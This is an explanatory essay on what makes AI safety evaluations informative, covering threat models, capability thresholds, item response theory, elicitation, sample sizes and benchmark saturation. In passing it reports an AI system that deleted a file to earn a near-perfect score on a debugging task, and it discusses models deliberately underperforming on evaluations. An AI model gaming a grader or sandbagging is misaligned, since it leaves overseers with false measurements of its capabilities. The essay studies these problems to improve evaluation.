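# What Makes a Safety Evaluation of an AI Model Informative: Difficulty, Contamination, Expert Authorship and Revision

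## What a safety evaluation is for, and what the design principles ask

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Developers, governments and specialist firms run these tests to help decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and with which safeguards. The dangers include help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and harm a model could cause by acting on its own.

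Developers have to test a language model to find out what it can do, because its abilities emerge during training and nobody programs them in one by one. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety plan that relies on evaluations. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) summarizes the procedure these plans share. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it, or stops training it until the risk is under control. If it fails, the developer assumes that it is probably safe.

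Much then depends on the quality of the tasks. The guidance repeatedly recommends making them hard, keeping them out of the training data, having subject experts write or check them, and expecting to repair them several times.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation consists of items, also called tasks. Each item is a single question or assignment with its own scoring rule. One item may be a multiple-choice question about virology, while another may require the model to find a security flaw in a whole program. For longer assignments, a model needs a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it open files, run commands and continue from one step to the next. Because the harness affects the score, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as testing the model and its harness together.

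The transcript is the record of everything the model wrote and did during an attempt. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded, usually by using an answer key that contains the correct answers or the checks a correct solution must pass. The verdict can depend on what the grader examines. In Anthropic's example, the transcript of an agent that books flights may end with a statement that the flight is booked, but the attempt succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

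Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They may reword the prompts, allow more time for reasoning, supply better tools or train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators who want to know what a malicious user could achieve may need more access than the public has, including versions of the model without safety training. If a model declines every question in a test on weapons, the test doesn't measure its knowledge of weapons.

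That last point depends on the distinction between capability and propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. A model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refuse to do so. A capability evaluation measures whether the model has that knowledge, and a propensity evaluation measures whether it refuses. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, includes a small propensity test of honesty, which checks whether models give answers that contradict what they learned in training.

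Capability tests and propensity tests cannot replace each other. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for unsafe tendencies in fields such as cybersecurity, the correlation across models between safety and general quality was only about 0.10. This figure is rough because the measure of quality comes from one public ranking, but some of the most capable models were also among the least safe. More capability makes a model more likely to pass a given item, whereas a propensity can do harm by excess or by deficiency, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. For example, a model can be so cautious that it refuses to help chemists, or so incautious that it helps criminals. Most of the design advice developed around capability tests, where "make the tasks hard" has a plain meaning. Its meaning is much less obvious for propensity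 tests.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A safety evaluation's result can mislead by making a dangerous model look safe (false reassurance) or a safe model look dangerous (a false alarm).

Both can come from mundane faults. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the key held 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied at random and so could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. CORE-Bench is not a safety evaluation, but if it had been one with a danger threshold of 50%, the first score would have made the model look safe.

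*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes an opposite case. An AI system had to debug a program, and its score depended on producing output that matched the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced no output, and earned a nearly perfect score.

A safety evaluation compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so a faulty grader that halves every score can put a dangerous model below the threshold. The same fault would not change the order of models on a leaderboard, which ranks them by score. Decisions based on a safety evaluation may also be hard to reverse. A customer who picks the wrong model from a leaderboard can switch, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) cannot recall the copies. Gekker and colleagues mention that false alarms can lead to needless limits on development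 and use, and to a loss of trust that may persist when a real risk appears.

A task must meet a different condition to avoid each of the two errors. A failure is reassuring only if success at the proxy task is *necessary* for the dangerous act, so that any model capable of the act would also pass the task. Barnett and Thiergart set this condition, but they doubt that anyone can currently show that it holds for models that act on their own, because such a model might cause harm by a route that no human would take and that does not require the tested skill. A pass justifies alarm only if success is close to *sufficient* for the act. Anthropic set that condition in July 2024 in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, a call offering to fund safety evaluations by outside organisations. It said that if a model scored highly, experts should believe that a major incident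 could follow.

A task can meet one condition and miss the other. A model that fails a basic chemistry exam is unlikely to be much help with a chemical weapon, but passing is little evidence that it would help. In a request for better tests, Anthropic candidly says that when models did well, experts usually realised that a high score on that version of the test was not enough to worry them. The company doesn't say how often this happened, and a developer has reasons to welcome such a conclusion about its own models.

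### From a decision to a task

Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a security firm that builds evaluations and is now called Irregular, recommend that evaluators start from the decision and work down to a task whose result would justify it. They follow one example through all the steps.

A decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. Before anyone designs a test, they need to know whether its score will settle the matter automatically or specialists will interpret it. Gekker and colleagues assume that specialists will interpret it, and that the decision maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,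 which joins nine countries and the European Union, has since officially advised establishing how a test's results will be used before designing it.

The next step is the threat model, which states who could cause which harm and by what steps. In the example, the decision maker is concerned only with insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. The earlier assumptions save work here, because nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plant.

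The threat model then determines which capabilities are worth testing. Gekker and colleagues would prioritize those that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow in scale. These criteria exclude general programming, because an employed developer can already program, and gathering information about the target from outside, because an insider already knows the target. The insider lacks the skill to move from one computer to others on the same network while keeping the ability to run harmful code there. An evaluator who skipped the threat model might well test programming and get an accurate result that is irrelevant to the threat.

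A capability threshold is the level of capability at which something must change. In the authors' example, it is the ability to produce code that spreads within the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They suggest tying the threshold to the security products that infrastructure operators in that jurisdiction must have in place, because code those products would stop is not much of a threat. They also want people to agree on thresholds during the design phase, to prevent disputes once the scores are in. A good threshold is convenient to measure, has a justified link to the threat, and leaves experts in little doubt whether a given result exceeds it.

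A suitable task might then put the model in a simulated network with the required protections, give it an employee's access, and have the grader check how far it got. A model exactly at the 10% threshold would fail five attempts in a row more often than not, so a handful of failures cannot show that a model is below the threshold.

The figure is an illustrative assumption, and nothing in the example shows that 10% is dangerous and 5% is not. The chain is useful because it makes all such assumptions explicit, so people can object to them.

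### Two lists of principles

Anthropic attached ten principles to its 2024 call. In shortened form:

1. The tasks are difficult enough to bear on the danger levels in the company's safety policy, or on the performance of human experts.
2. The model has not seen them in training, where that is possible and useful.
3. They run efficiently, with automation where possible.
4. There are many of them, preferably 1,000 or 10,000, though a small set of high quality also has value.
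5. Subject experts write or review any test of expert performance.
6. Formats go beyond multiple choice, for example to practical tasks or trials with people.
7. Human experts provide a baseline for comparison.
8. Documentation covers how the builders made the test and where it is likely to mislead.
9. Builders start with one to five tasks, run a model on them, read the transcripts, and only then revise and expand.
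10. The threat modelling is realistic, so that a high score would convince experts of a serious danger.

Some of the design principles conflict. Writing ten thousand tasks takes time from the same scarce experts who are needed to write each task carefully, and Anthropic notes that few of them have both deep knowledge of a subject and the coding skills the work requires.

Gekker and colleagues list six properties, which again include realism and absence from the training data. They propose that an adapted task differs enough from the original if connecting the two is harder than solving the new version, but they admit that this is difficult to establish in practice.

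The design principles set a different requirement for difficulty than Anthropic does. An item should have an *explicit* difficulty, with a clear relation to the threshold, and the builder should map every output that would count as a pass to ensure that no route is easier than the intended one. Human solving time can be a poor guide to difficulty. Some cryptography puzzles take a long time only because a computer must try many possibilities after a person has worked out the solution.

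The remaining three properties concern what evaluators can learn from a result. First, the builder should name the skill precisely, since "writing malware" and writing code that the most common security products fail to detect are different abilities, and they bear differently on a decision. Second, the evaluation should have high signal density, meaning that each attempt yields a lot of information, for example through checkpoints. Without checkpoints, a model that gets 90% of a procedure right and fails at the last step scores zero, the same as a model that understood nothing. Third, the scoring should fit the threat. If the concern is a model acting alone, only complete success may count, but if it is a model helping a human attacker, success at separate steps matters because the human can do the rest.

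The six principles don't include expert authorship or repeated revision, although both were on Anthropic's list. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, Irregular's earlier version of the same advice, treats quality checks and trial runs as general good engineering practice, too ordinary to need discussion.

The principles can conflict. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can discover new security flaws. If a flaw used in the test was in the training data, Gekker and colleagues note, the model may produce the solution from memory. Even if it wasn't, a model that can search the internet may find someone else's description of the flaw. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online.

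Difficulty, the first of the four recurring principles, should matter because a test that every strong model passes, or that every model fails, cannot show which models have crossed a threshold. Absence from the training data should matter because a model can reproduce a stored answer without having the ability being tested. Expert authorship should matter because a layperson may not know which step of a harmful project is the hard one, or whether the answer key is right. Revision should matter because many faults in items, graders and harnesses become apparent only when a model encounters them.

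The design principles are plausible, but they are practitioners' advice rather than measured results. Gekker and colleagues call their paper a practitioners' perspective and leave experimental validation of the guidelines to future work. Anthropic says that it learned its principles by trial and error. NIST, the American standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge, and it took comments on the document until March 2026. People who have built many evaluations are worth listening to, but they rarely see how the same evaluation would have turned out if they had ignored their own advice. Other evidence is needed to show whether each principle makes a result more informative, and by how much.

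## Measurement theory: when a task's difficulty makes it informative

For difficulty, "more informative" has a precise meaning that comes from educational testing. Examiners use item response theory, a family of statistical models from the 1950s, to work out how much they can learn from each question about the person answering it. Researchers now apply it to AI by treating AI models as the test-takers.

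### The success curve and the information in an item

The theory puts test-takers and items on a single scale. A model has an ability, θ, and an item has a difficulty, b, in the same units. The probability that the model succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The probability of success, P, follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 1 as ability rises above the difficulty and 0 as it falls below. The item's discrimination, a, sets the steepness of the curve. With a = 1.5, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5.

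Nobody can observe these numbers directly. Researchers give many items to many models and estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. The share of models that fail an item is a poor measure of its difficulty because it depends on which models took the test. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that the capability of the failing models also matters. An item that only weak models fail is easier than one that the same number of strong models fail.

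The information an item gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing the item and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a given a, this quantity is largest when P is one half, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. If the model is almost certain to pass, the evaluator learns little from seeing it pass. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) uses this quantity to choose test items.

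If a = 1.5, an item that matches the model's ability provides information of 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. If the item is two units too easy, the model passes 95% of the time and the information drops to about 0.10. One matched item provides as much information as between five and six of the easy ones. Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty matched items give a standard error of about 0.3 units, and an evaluator would need about 110 of the easy items to get the same precision.

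Multiple-choice questions complicate this, because a model that knows nothing can still pick the right option. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) lists this guessability, c, as a third characteristic of an item. With four options c is about 0.25, and the chance of success becomes c + (1 − c) times the curve above. The success rate then never falls below 25%, and the information changes as follows (again with a = 1.5):

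| Item, relative to the model | P, open answer | Information | P, four options | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units too easy | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Two units too hard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

An open-answer item is equally informative whether it is too hard or too easy by a given amount. With four answer options, an item that is too hard provides only about a sixth as much information as one that is too easy by the same amount, because most of the few correct answers are lucky guesses. Making items harder is therefore riskier for a multiple-choice test than for a practical task.

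Discrimination has a large effect because the formula squares it. A perfectly matched item with a = 0.5 gives 0.06, less than the sharper item gives when it is two units off. Hard items don't always discriminate well. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics were relatively difficult for the models but separated them least. When discrimination is close to zero, the difficulty estimate also becomes unstable, because the calculation divides by a number near zero.

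An item's discrimination also changes when its wording changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates for the same mathematics problems in different languages. The average rank correlation for discrimination was only 0.10, although guessing floors tended to agree. Evaluators who translate a test would have to re-estimate each item's discrimination.

### Putting the information at the threshold

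A test item is informative about a particular range of ability. A leaderboard needs items that are informative in the range where the competing models fall, whereas a safety test needs items that are informative near the capability threshold, which may be outside that range.

Suppose that today's models have abilities between −1 and 1, and that the danger begins at 3. Test A has forty open-answer items of difficulty 0, and test B has forty of difficulty 3, all with a = 1.5. Two current models with abilities −1 and 1 would score about 7 and 33 on test A, which ranks them very well, but about 0 and 2 on test B. Suppose two stronger models later appear with abilities 2 and 4, one on each side of the danger threshold. They would score about 38 and 40 on test A, a gap that luck or a few errors in the answer key could erase, but about 7 and 33 on test B. A builder who had judged the tests by how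 well they ranked the first two models would have discarded test B, the test needed to tell the two stronger models apart.

Hard questions don't guarantee precise measurement of the strongest models. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and its builders kept only those that models of the time could not reliably answer. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted the success curve to 29 models' answers to about a fifth of the questions. These questions were most informative in the range where most of the models were, and much less so above it, where only the two or three strongest were. Engineering questions were the hardest on average and had the lowest typical discrimination. They still had the largest share of their information at the top of the scale, but they make up only 4% of the exam. With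 so few models, the exact location of the information peak varied between runs of the fitting procedure.

Sharma and colleagues also had to discard 85 of 513 questions because all 29 models got them wrong. These questions were too hard for the models, but the data do not show by how much. Hofmann and colleagues describe the same limit in their method, which in effect assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no model has solved. They recommend refitting as new models appear.

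If a safety test's threshold is above every existing model's ability, records of model performance cannot show how a new task's difficulty compares with that threshold. The builder has to rely on the threat model and on human judgement of how hard the task is, and some evidence suggests that human judgement is a poor guide.

That evidence comes from Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the success curve. These statistical models estimate a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population.

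One of the benchmarks was GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that their writers had labelled by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, the median difficulty for the models was nearly the same at each level, though chemistry was harder for them than physics or biology. The institute suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either explanation would be a problem for an evaluator who rates task difficulty by human judgement, although one set of exam questions is limited evidence about practical tasks.

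When item difficulties are known, an evaluator can choose items to suit the model. Hofmann and colleagues estimated item difficulties from 102 models, then tested six others at many points during their training. After each answer, their procedure chose the item that would be most informative at the model's current estimated ability. To check whether the results generalized, they used one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten items, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random items. With 500 items, the gap narrowed, with average errors of 8.3 and 9.1 places.

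Earlier critics spoke of a "false promise" of item response theory because short tests built with it made scores vary more between training steps. Hofmann and colleagues confirm this problem for fixed selections of items and find that adaptive selection removes it. Their experiments used ordinary benchmarks and partly trained models, so they don't show that a dangerous-capability test would benefit as much from adaptive selection.

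A safety evaluator could use the same procedure to target the threshold, stopping once the model's whole error bar is on one side of it. However, Gekker and colleagues warn that a suite whose tasks change with the model's answers may become inconsistent or unreliable.

### What failures rule out and successes rule in

A failure and a success on the same task usually provide different amounts of evidence. If a task is two units easier than the threat, again with a = 1.5, a model at the threshold would fail it only 5% of the time, so a single failure is fair evidence that the model is below the threshold. A success is very weak evidence of danger, because a model at the threshold passes 95% of the time and a model one unit below it passes 82%.

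The reverse is true of a task two units harder than the threshold, where a success is more informative than a failure. A model at the threshold passes about 5% of the time and a model one unit lower about 1%, so a success is more than four times as likely from the more dangerous model. Their failure rates are 95% and 99%, so a failure hardly distinguishes them. Failure on an easy task can therefore rule danger out, and success on a hard task can rule it in, provided that the hard task is realistic enough for success to demonstrate a dangerous capability.

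Failure at an easier task can rule out a dangerous ability only if the task is easier for the model. Reading a screen and clicking the right button is easier for a person than writing malware, but it may be harder for some models. Their failure at clicking would then be no evidence about whether they can write malware. This is Barnett and Thiergart's condition, that success at the proxy task must be necessary for the dangerous act, expressed on the ability scale. One reason not to assume the condition holds is that writers' difficulty labels are only weakly related to how difficult tasks are for models.

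Ruling out a capability also requires good elicitation, since a poorly equipped model performs as if it were less able. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which gives an example argument that an AI system cannot enable a cyberattack, requires evaluators to show separately that the test ran without material errors and drew out the model's capabilities as fully as the risk demands.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. When the researchers withheld screenshots in 200 test cases, the average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. An evaluator who looked only at unsafe actions would have concluded that the agents were safer, when they had become less able to act.

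How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators have to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people they are worried about could. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must get close to the true limit of its abilities, and that nobody can currently show they have done so, partly because a model might underperform on purpose. This objection doesn't apply to a success on a hard task, because poor elicitation cannot create an ability the model lacks, although a leaked answer or a lenient grader can still produce a false success.

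Developers also want a warning before a model reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual method of setting a pass mark that a model should reach while it is still some distance below the threshold. Developers measure this distance, called the safety buffer, in training computation or months. The method works only if models reach the pass mark well before they become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can robustly justify that assumption, because a model could gain the ability to pass the evaluation and the dangerous ability at the same time.

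Once a model passes the easier tests, they can no longer rule anything out, and there may be no convincing hard test to replace them. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports, for example, that the model reached the top of many of the concrete tests and that the company relied on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low. According to the summary, Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy puts less weight on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

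### How many attempts, and how many tasks

The earlier example of an insider attack on infrastructure set the threshold at success in 10% of attempts. A model that succeeds at exactly that rate has a 0.9²⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of failing 29 independent attempts in a row. Twenty-nine consecutive failures therefore exclude a 10% success rate at 95% confidence. Twenty are not enough, because they are compatible with any rate up to about 14%. If the dangerous rate were 1%, the evaluator would need 299 consecutive failures.

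If one attempt succeeds, an evaluator needs 46 attempts in total to exclude a 10% rate. Showing that the rate is above 10% would take seven successes in a run of 29 attempts. One to six successes in that run would not establish whether the rate is above or below 10%, so people who agree on a threshold in advance should also agree on what to do in that case.

These numbers are rates per attempt, but an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt works 10% of the time and the attacker can easily retry, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, provided the failures are random. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times with 14 models point out that two agents can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. The first kind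 of failure is easier for a company deploying the agent to manage, but a defender should worry more about the second, because a persistent attacker can get past random failures by retrying.

The calculations also assume that the attempts are independent samples of the tasks the evaluator wants to know about, but repeated attempts at one task are not. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all tasks of some kind and 10% of the time on the other half, so its true average is 50%. If the evaluator picks ten tasks at random and runs each one once, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Running each of those ten tasks thirty times reduces it only to 13 points, while spreading the same 300 runs over 300 different tasks would reduce it to 3. Similarly, 29 failures on one simulated network show only that the model rarely breaks into that network.

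NIST's publication distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Safety decisions almost always require generalized accuracy, because attackers choose their own targets. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that some pairs of models might differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual error bar calculation, which divides the spread of scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Mixed models gave the narrowest error bars for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

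They also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both at solving word problems about simple tables and at judging whether logical arguments were valid. Results varied more from one question to another in the table problems, and more from run to run in the logic problems. An evaluator with money for extra runs would learn more by adding new questions to the table task and repeating existing questions in the logic task.

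Even this covers only tasks that resemble the ones in the test. Attacks that experts picked by hand aren't a random sample of what attackers might try, and no formula corrects for that. Gekker and colleagues ask how a builder could verify that a suite contains enough similar challenges to imply that a model that fails all of them would fail elsewhere. They advise letting tasks overlap in what they cover, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion, but they don't say how many challenges are enough.

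Adding tasks also doesn't reduce some kinds of grading error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines tests in which a language model does the grading. If the grader consistently favours one system, that preference affects every item, and only additional graders can average it out. The paper recommends reporting the smallest difference between two systems the test could reliably detect, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of one system's score.

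When tasks are expensive to run, grading their steps separately can recover some of the information lost by scoring only the whole task. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one model completes each step 60% of the time while another does so 10% of the time. If the steps succeed independently, the first model completes the whole attack in about 8% of attempts and the second in one of 100,000. In twenty attempts scored only as pass or fail, the first model has a 20% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look the same as the second. If the evaluator also tests each step separately by starting the models at that step, twenty rounds produce a hundred results per model, with about 60 passes for the first and 10 for the second.

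Those hundred results give less information than results from a hundred separate tasks would, because they all share one network and one set of tools. An average over steps can also hide a bottleneck. A model that always completes the first four steps of a five-step attack but never the fifth scores 80% without ever finishing the attack. Reporting the rate of complete success alongside the average avoids this problem, and Gekker and colleagues cite a cybersecurity benchmark that does so.

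### Whether one scale can describe a model

All these calculations assume that a model has a single level of ability for each kind of task. But language models perform unevenly, and if a model can fail easy items and pass hard ones, failure on an easy task no longer rules out success on the dangerous one.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for such patterns in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, yet on 2,158 questions (37%) exactly one of them was right. Disagreement on this scale can occur without such patterns. Both models answered about 56% of the questions correctly, and two models with that success rate whose successes were unrelated would disagree on nearly half the questions. The success curve alone predicts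 frequent disagreement when items are near a model's ability.

Some of the unevenness also had little to do with ability. On a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles, one model was right on all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse. The data don't include the models' replies, but the obvious explanation is that each model gave the same one every time. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. When they removed that contribution, the typical model moved 61 places in the ranking.

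Modest unevenness remained. In a separate analysis of 100 models, the researchers hid some of the results and tried to predict them. Their prediction error (log loss) fell from 0.354 to 0.332 when they let particular models suit particular items, even after they had accounted for differences between tasks and between correct answers.

Other studies find that one dimension captures most of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 and 0.73 respectively. The first study extracted several factors, while the second found a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing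 and specialist knowledge. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a possible explanation for the pattern. All these models first learned to predict internet text, and this shared training may dominate how they perform on almost any task.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the subjects in Humanity's Last Exam behave like separate abilities. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation in the answers, about what a single ability would produce by chance. In simulations, their most sensitive method detected subject abilities with a correlation of 0.8 about four times in five, so clearly separate abilities are unlikely. However, the models' rankings agreed less across subjects than a single ability would predict, with a typical correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.68 in the simulations.

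These replies support using a single scale to compare models in general. Studies that include both weak and strong models will find a large general factor because the strong models do better at nearly everything. But a safety decision concerns one model, which may be dangerous because of its particular strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability number and finds that this number predicts benchmark scores well, but it also cites a second dimension found in nearly the same data. Models at one end of this dimension are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A general score would understate what such a model could do in a cyberattack.

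One alternative is to estimate many narrow abilities at once. *Beyond Scores* (2026) did this for mathematics and used a model's ability profile from one benchmark to predict which questions it would solve on another. Given one question the model solved and one it didn't, the method identified the solved one about 77% to 86% of the time. The single-ability method used for comparison performed at chance because it couldn't distinguish between unseen questions, so the result doesn't show that profiles are better than a properly calibrated single scale.

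An easier remedy is to use a separate scale for each capability. Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale per benchmark, after finding that a single scale for all benchmarks gave worse results, as did statistical models that included several abilities. For a safety test, the evaluator would estimate the scale from tasks within one threat model, such as moving through a protected network. The evaluator could then check whether the AI model passes fewer tasks as difficulty rises, as the fitted curve predicts. If it fails easy tasks and passes much harder ones, the evaluator should not take its failures on the easy tasks as reassurance.

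## The record of scores: how quickly evaluations become too easy

A test that suits today's models may be too easy for next year's. A test is saturated when strong models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Readers can check this claim against published score records.

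Two general tests, one in mathematics and one made of puzzle games, have detailed public records of scores. Neither is a safety evaluation, but their builders intended them to stay hard, so the records give some idea of how long careful design can keep a test difficult.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The fifty most difficult formed Tier 4, which dates from July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, xAI's Grok 4 that month solved one of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private, a score of 2%. The connection failed on eight problems, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong, so the score may somewhat understate the model's ability.

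Later models scored steadily higher. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, 41 of them private. TNW (2026), a technology news site, lists OpenAI's figures of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% (40 problems out of 41) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a third-party tracker that cites Epoch's data, has since listed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100%. Within about fourteen months, a tier that had been nearly impossible became nearly useless for ranking the best models.

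These scores don't form a single series, because the problems changed. Doroshenko, whose newsletter follows benchmark results, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.5% on the corrected set, about twenty points more than on the old one. Faulty problems probably lowered the earlier score, though the settings of the two runs may also have differed. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original fifty problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could earn credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. In November 2025, Epoch had also raised the limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) tenfold, because more and more attempts were exceeding it.

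Contamination can also raise scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28, but two of them did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant. Leaked solutions are therefore unlikely to explain these two models' scores, but the comparison doesn't cover Astra.

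GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. According to Epoch's account, quoted by longform.social, the problem's author hadn't known that the preprint existed.

Changes to the problems cannot explain the whole rise, because on the corrected set alone, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 24 problems (58.5%) and Astra solved 40.

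### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, after trying it on about 500 members of the public.

Whether models have now saturated it depends on the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its launch in September. The same day, ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% for Astra. For that run it used an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results at each setting of reasoning effort:

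| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The test still distinguishes between a single model's settings with the standard harness, but with the adapter it is saturated and the settings score almost the same. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

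Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very fast rise.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any user of OpenAI's API can turn on.

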